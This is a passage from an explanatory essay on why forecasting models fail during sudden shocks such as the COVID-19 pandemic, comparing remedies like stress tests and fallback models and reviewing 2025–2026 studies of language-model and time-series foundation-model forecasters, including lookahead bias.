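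Some failures depend only on the size of a shock. Traffic to the website of the British online grocer Ocado rose to four times its previous peak. Ocado's security software misclassified the customers as an attack and tried to block them until managers stepped in. A simulation with enough extra visitors could have exposed this fault without predicting why they would come.

Forecasting what customers will find or buy requires a more specific guess. Instacart's found rate fell from 93% to 61%, so assuming no change would have produced an error of 32 points. A scenario with a found rate of 50% would have reduced the error to 11 points, but one with a rate of 20% would have been off by 41, worse than assuming no change. Someone would also have had to decide when to switch to the scenario.

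Local emergencies are the strongest argument for more careful sampling, because each storm or strike adds a different set of conditions to the records. They are still an imperfect guide to a pandemic, because suppliers can restock a city from elsewhere after a storm, but in March 2020 customers were emptying shelves across the country at once.

The two-worlds argument assumes that no input distinguishes the worlds, so better inputs can weaken it. One example is the French mobile-phone data on how many people were at work. Such an input helps if it varied in the past and its relation to the outcome still holds. A "stay-at-home order" column would not have helped, because it would have been 0 in every record from 2017 to 2019. Any coefficient for it would have fitted those records equally well, and the usual penalty on large coefficients would have set it to zero.

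Schuren also suggested replacing some inputs with their percentage changes. If a price jumps from $10 to $30 and stays there, the price remains outside the range of the training data, but its daily change is unusual only once. The model then returns to normal sooner, as long as price changes still relate to the outcome as they did before.

| Measure | What it buys | What someone must still guess |
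|---|---|---|
| More inclusive sampling | Accuracy for known groups, sites and seasons | Behaviour in a regime without records |
| Longer history | A better estimate of how often shocks occur | Whether the next one will resemble them |
| Stress test | Knowledge of which systems fail in a given scenario | The scenario |
| Fallback model, such as EDF's every-day-a-Saturday forecaster | Smaller losses if demand moves the expected way | The direction of the change and when to switch |
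| Inputs that signal a shock | Faster adjustment | Whether the old relation holds at unfamiliar values |
| Records from a place hit earlier, such as Italy | A rough guide for the first days | How alike the two places are |
| Robust training | Protection against a chosen set of changes | The set |

Crisis data can also mislead a model after the crisis ends. Schuren warned that a model trained on panic buying might predict that it would continue, even though customers with full cupboards may buy nothing for months. Schuren instead proposed keeping an efficient model for ordinary times and a less efficient but more robust one for emergencies.

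### Whether very broad training changes the argument

Language models learn from text about wars, bank runs and earlier epidemics. Time-series foundation models learn from large datasets from many fields, then forecast new series without being refitted. Both draw on a far wider range of conditions than a grocer or an airline could record, so they may recognise a shock that resembles an old one. But when the same past and current inputs could lead to different outcomes, even a very broadly trained model has to make the same forecast whichever outcome follows.

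Researchers cannot test such models fairly on the pandemic, because their training data may include what happened. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) measured how confidently the language model Llama-3.3-70B recalled companies' results. The model's confidence was above 0.5 for 2.1% of company quarters from its training period, but below 0.00001 for all 6,619 later ones.

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two models on the same questions about the last quarter of 2024. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that quarter, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On events after both models' cutoffs, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21. Always answering 50% would score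 0.25. Telling models to ignore what they knew removed only about half of their advantage on older questions.

Even these comparisons depend on knowing when the training data end. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the true cutoff can be a few months later than the stated one. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* cites a finding that the measured decline after a cutoff depends on how researchers build the benchmark.

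Newer systems forecast much better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several are statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, though the comparison extrapolates from human forecasts made in 2024. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for current information before it answers, so its accuracy does not come from training data alone. Searching helps with a shock only once there is news of it.

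More capable models can do worse than less capable ones when a trend breaks. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) gave language models the first 60 steps of simulated epidemics, which grew exponentially until a public-health measure reversed them. The rank correlation between a model's general capability and its forecast quality was −0.62. When growth was linear before a similar crash, the correlation was +0.61. The more capable models had raised their upper estimates to follow the exponential growth, so their forecasts were further off when it stopped.

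When the models were given COVID-19 case counts from 60 countries as numbers alone, the correlation was −0.54. Naming the country and the start date raised it to +0.39, but the models may have reproduced what happened in 2020 from their training data. Naming the country did not help with hyperinflation. Claude Opus 4.6's output mentioned that a currency reform could stabilise Brazil's prices, but its middle estimates still followed the trend and were about seven million times too high.

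Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19 and hyperinflation series because their trends broke, and that choice penalises any model that expects growth to continue. Their measles data, from 1,339 American state seasons, do not have this problem. On these data, more capable models did better at forecasting two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse at forecasting 20 weeks ahead (−0.41).

*Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports that time-series models' errors in forecasting GDP rose during the pandemic, doubling in some cases. Chronos and Moirai held up best, but both were released years after the shock began, so their training data may have included similar series from the pandemic. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) found that models of market volatility kept the same ranking after March 2020,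 though the gaps between them widened. That paper's pandemic split and its check for leaked data are separate tests.

Data from after training give a cleaner comparison. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) tested models on 101 American economic series. From November 2025 to June 2026, AutoARIMA, an automated version of a decades-old statistical method, had the lowest average error. It scored 0.722, where each error is divided by that of a naive forecast on past data. Google's TimesFM-3 scored 0.857, worse than every method except the naive benchmarks. Over the full test from January 2025, TimesFM-3 extended recent movements too far in a few series, including the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates, which raised its average error.

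*Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (Pan and Ezzat, 2026) reports better results on prices from 2025. With data on demand, solar power and fuel prices, Chronos 2 had an average error of 4.11, compared with 4.64 for AutoARIMA. Without those data, its error was 4.70, so its advantage depended on current information about the market. Averaging its forecasts with those of a specialised electricity model cut the error to 3.92.

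Both models also did well during price spikes, but Pan and Ezzat defined spikes as the highest and lowest 5% of prices in the test year. A tenth of the hours therefore count as spikes even in a calm year. Average errors can also hide large errors when conditions change. *Severe but Harmless* (2026) cites traffic forecasts that were off by 3 mph overall but by about 11 mph when traffic moved from one regime to another.

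*Impermanent* (2026) avoids leaked answers by using a live benchmark, in which models must submit forecasts before the outcomes exist. The benchmark can measure how models handle a shock only if one happens while it is running.
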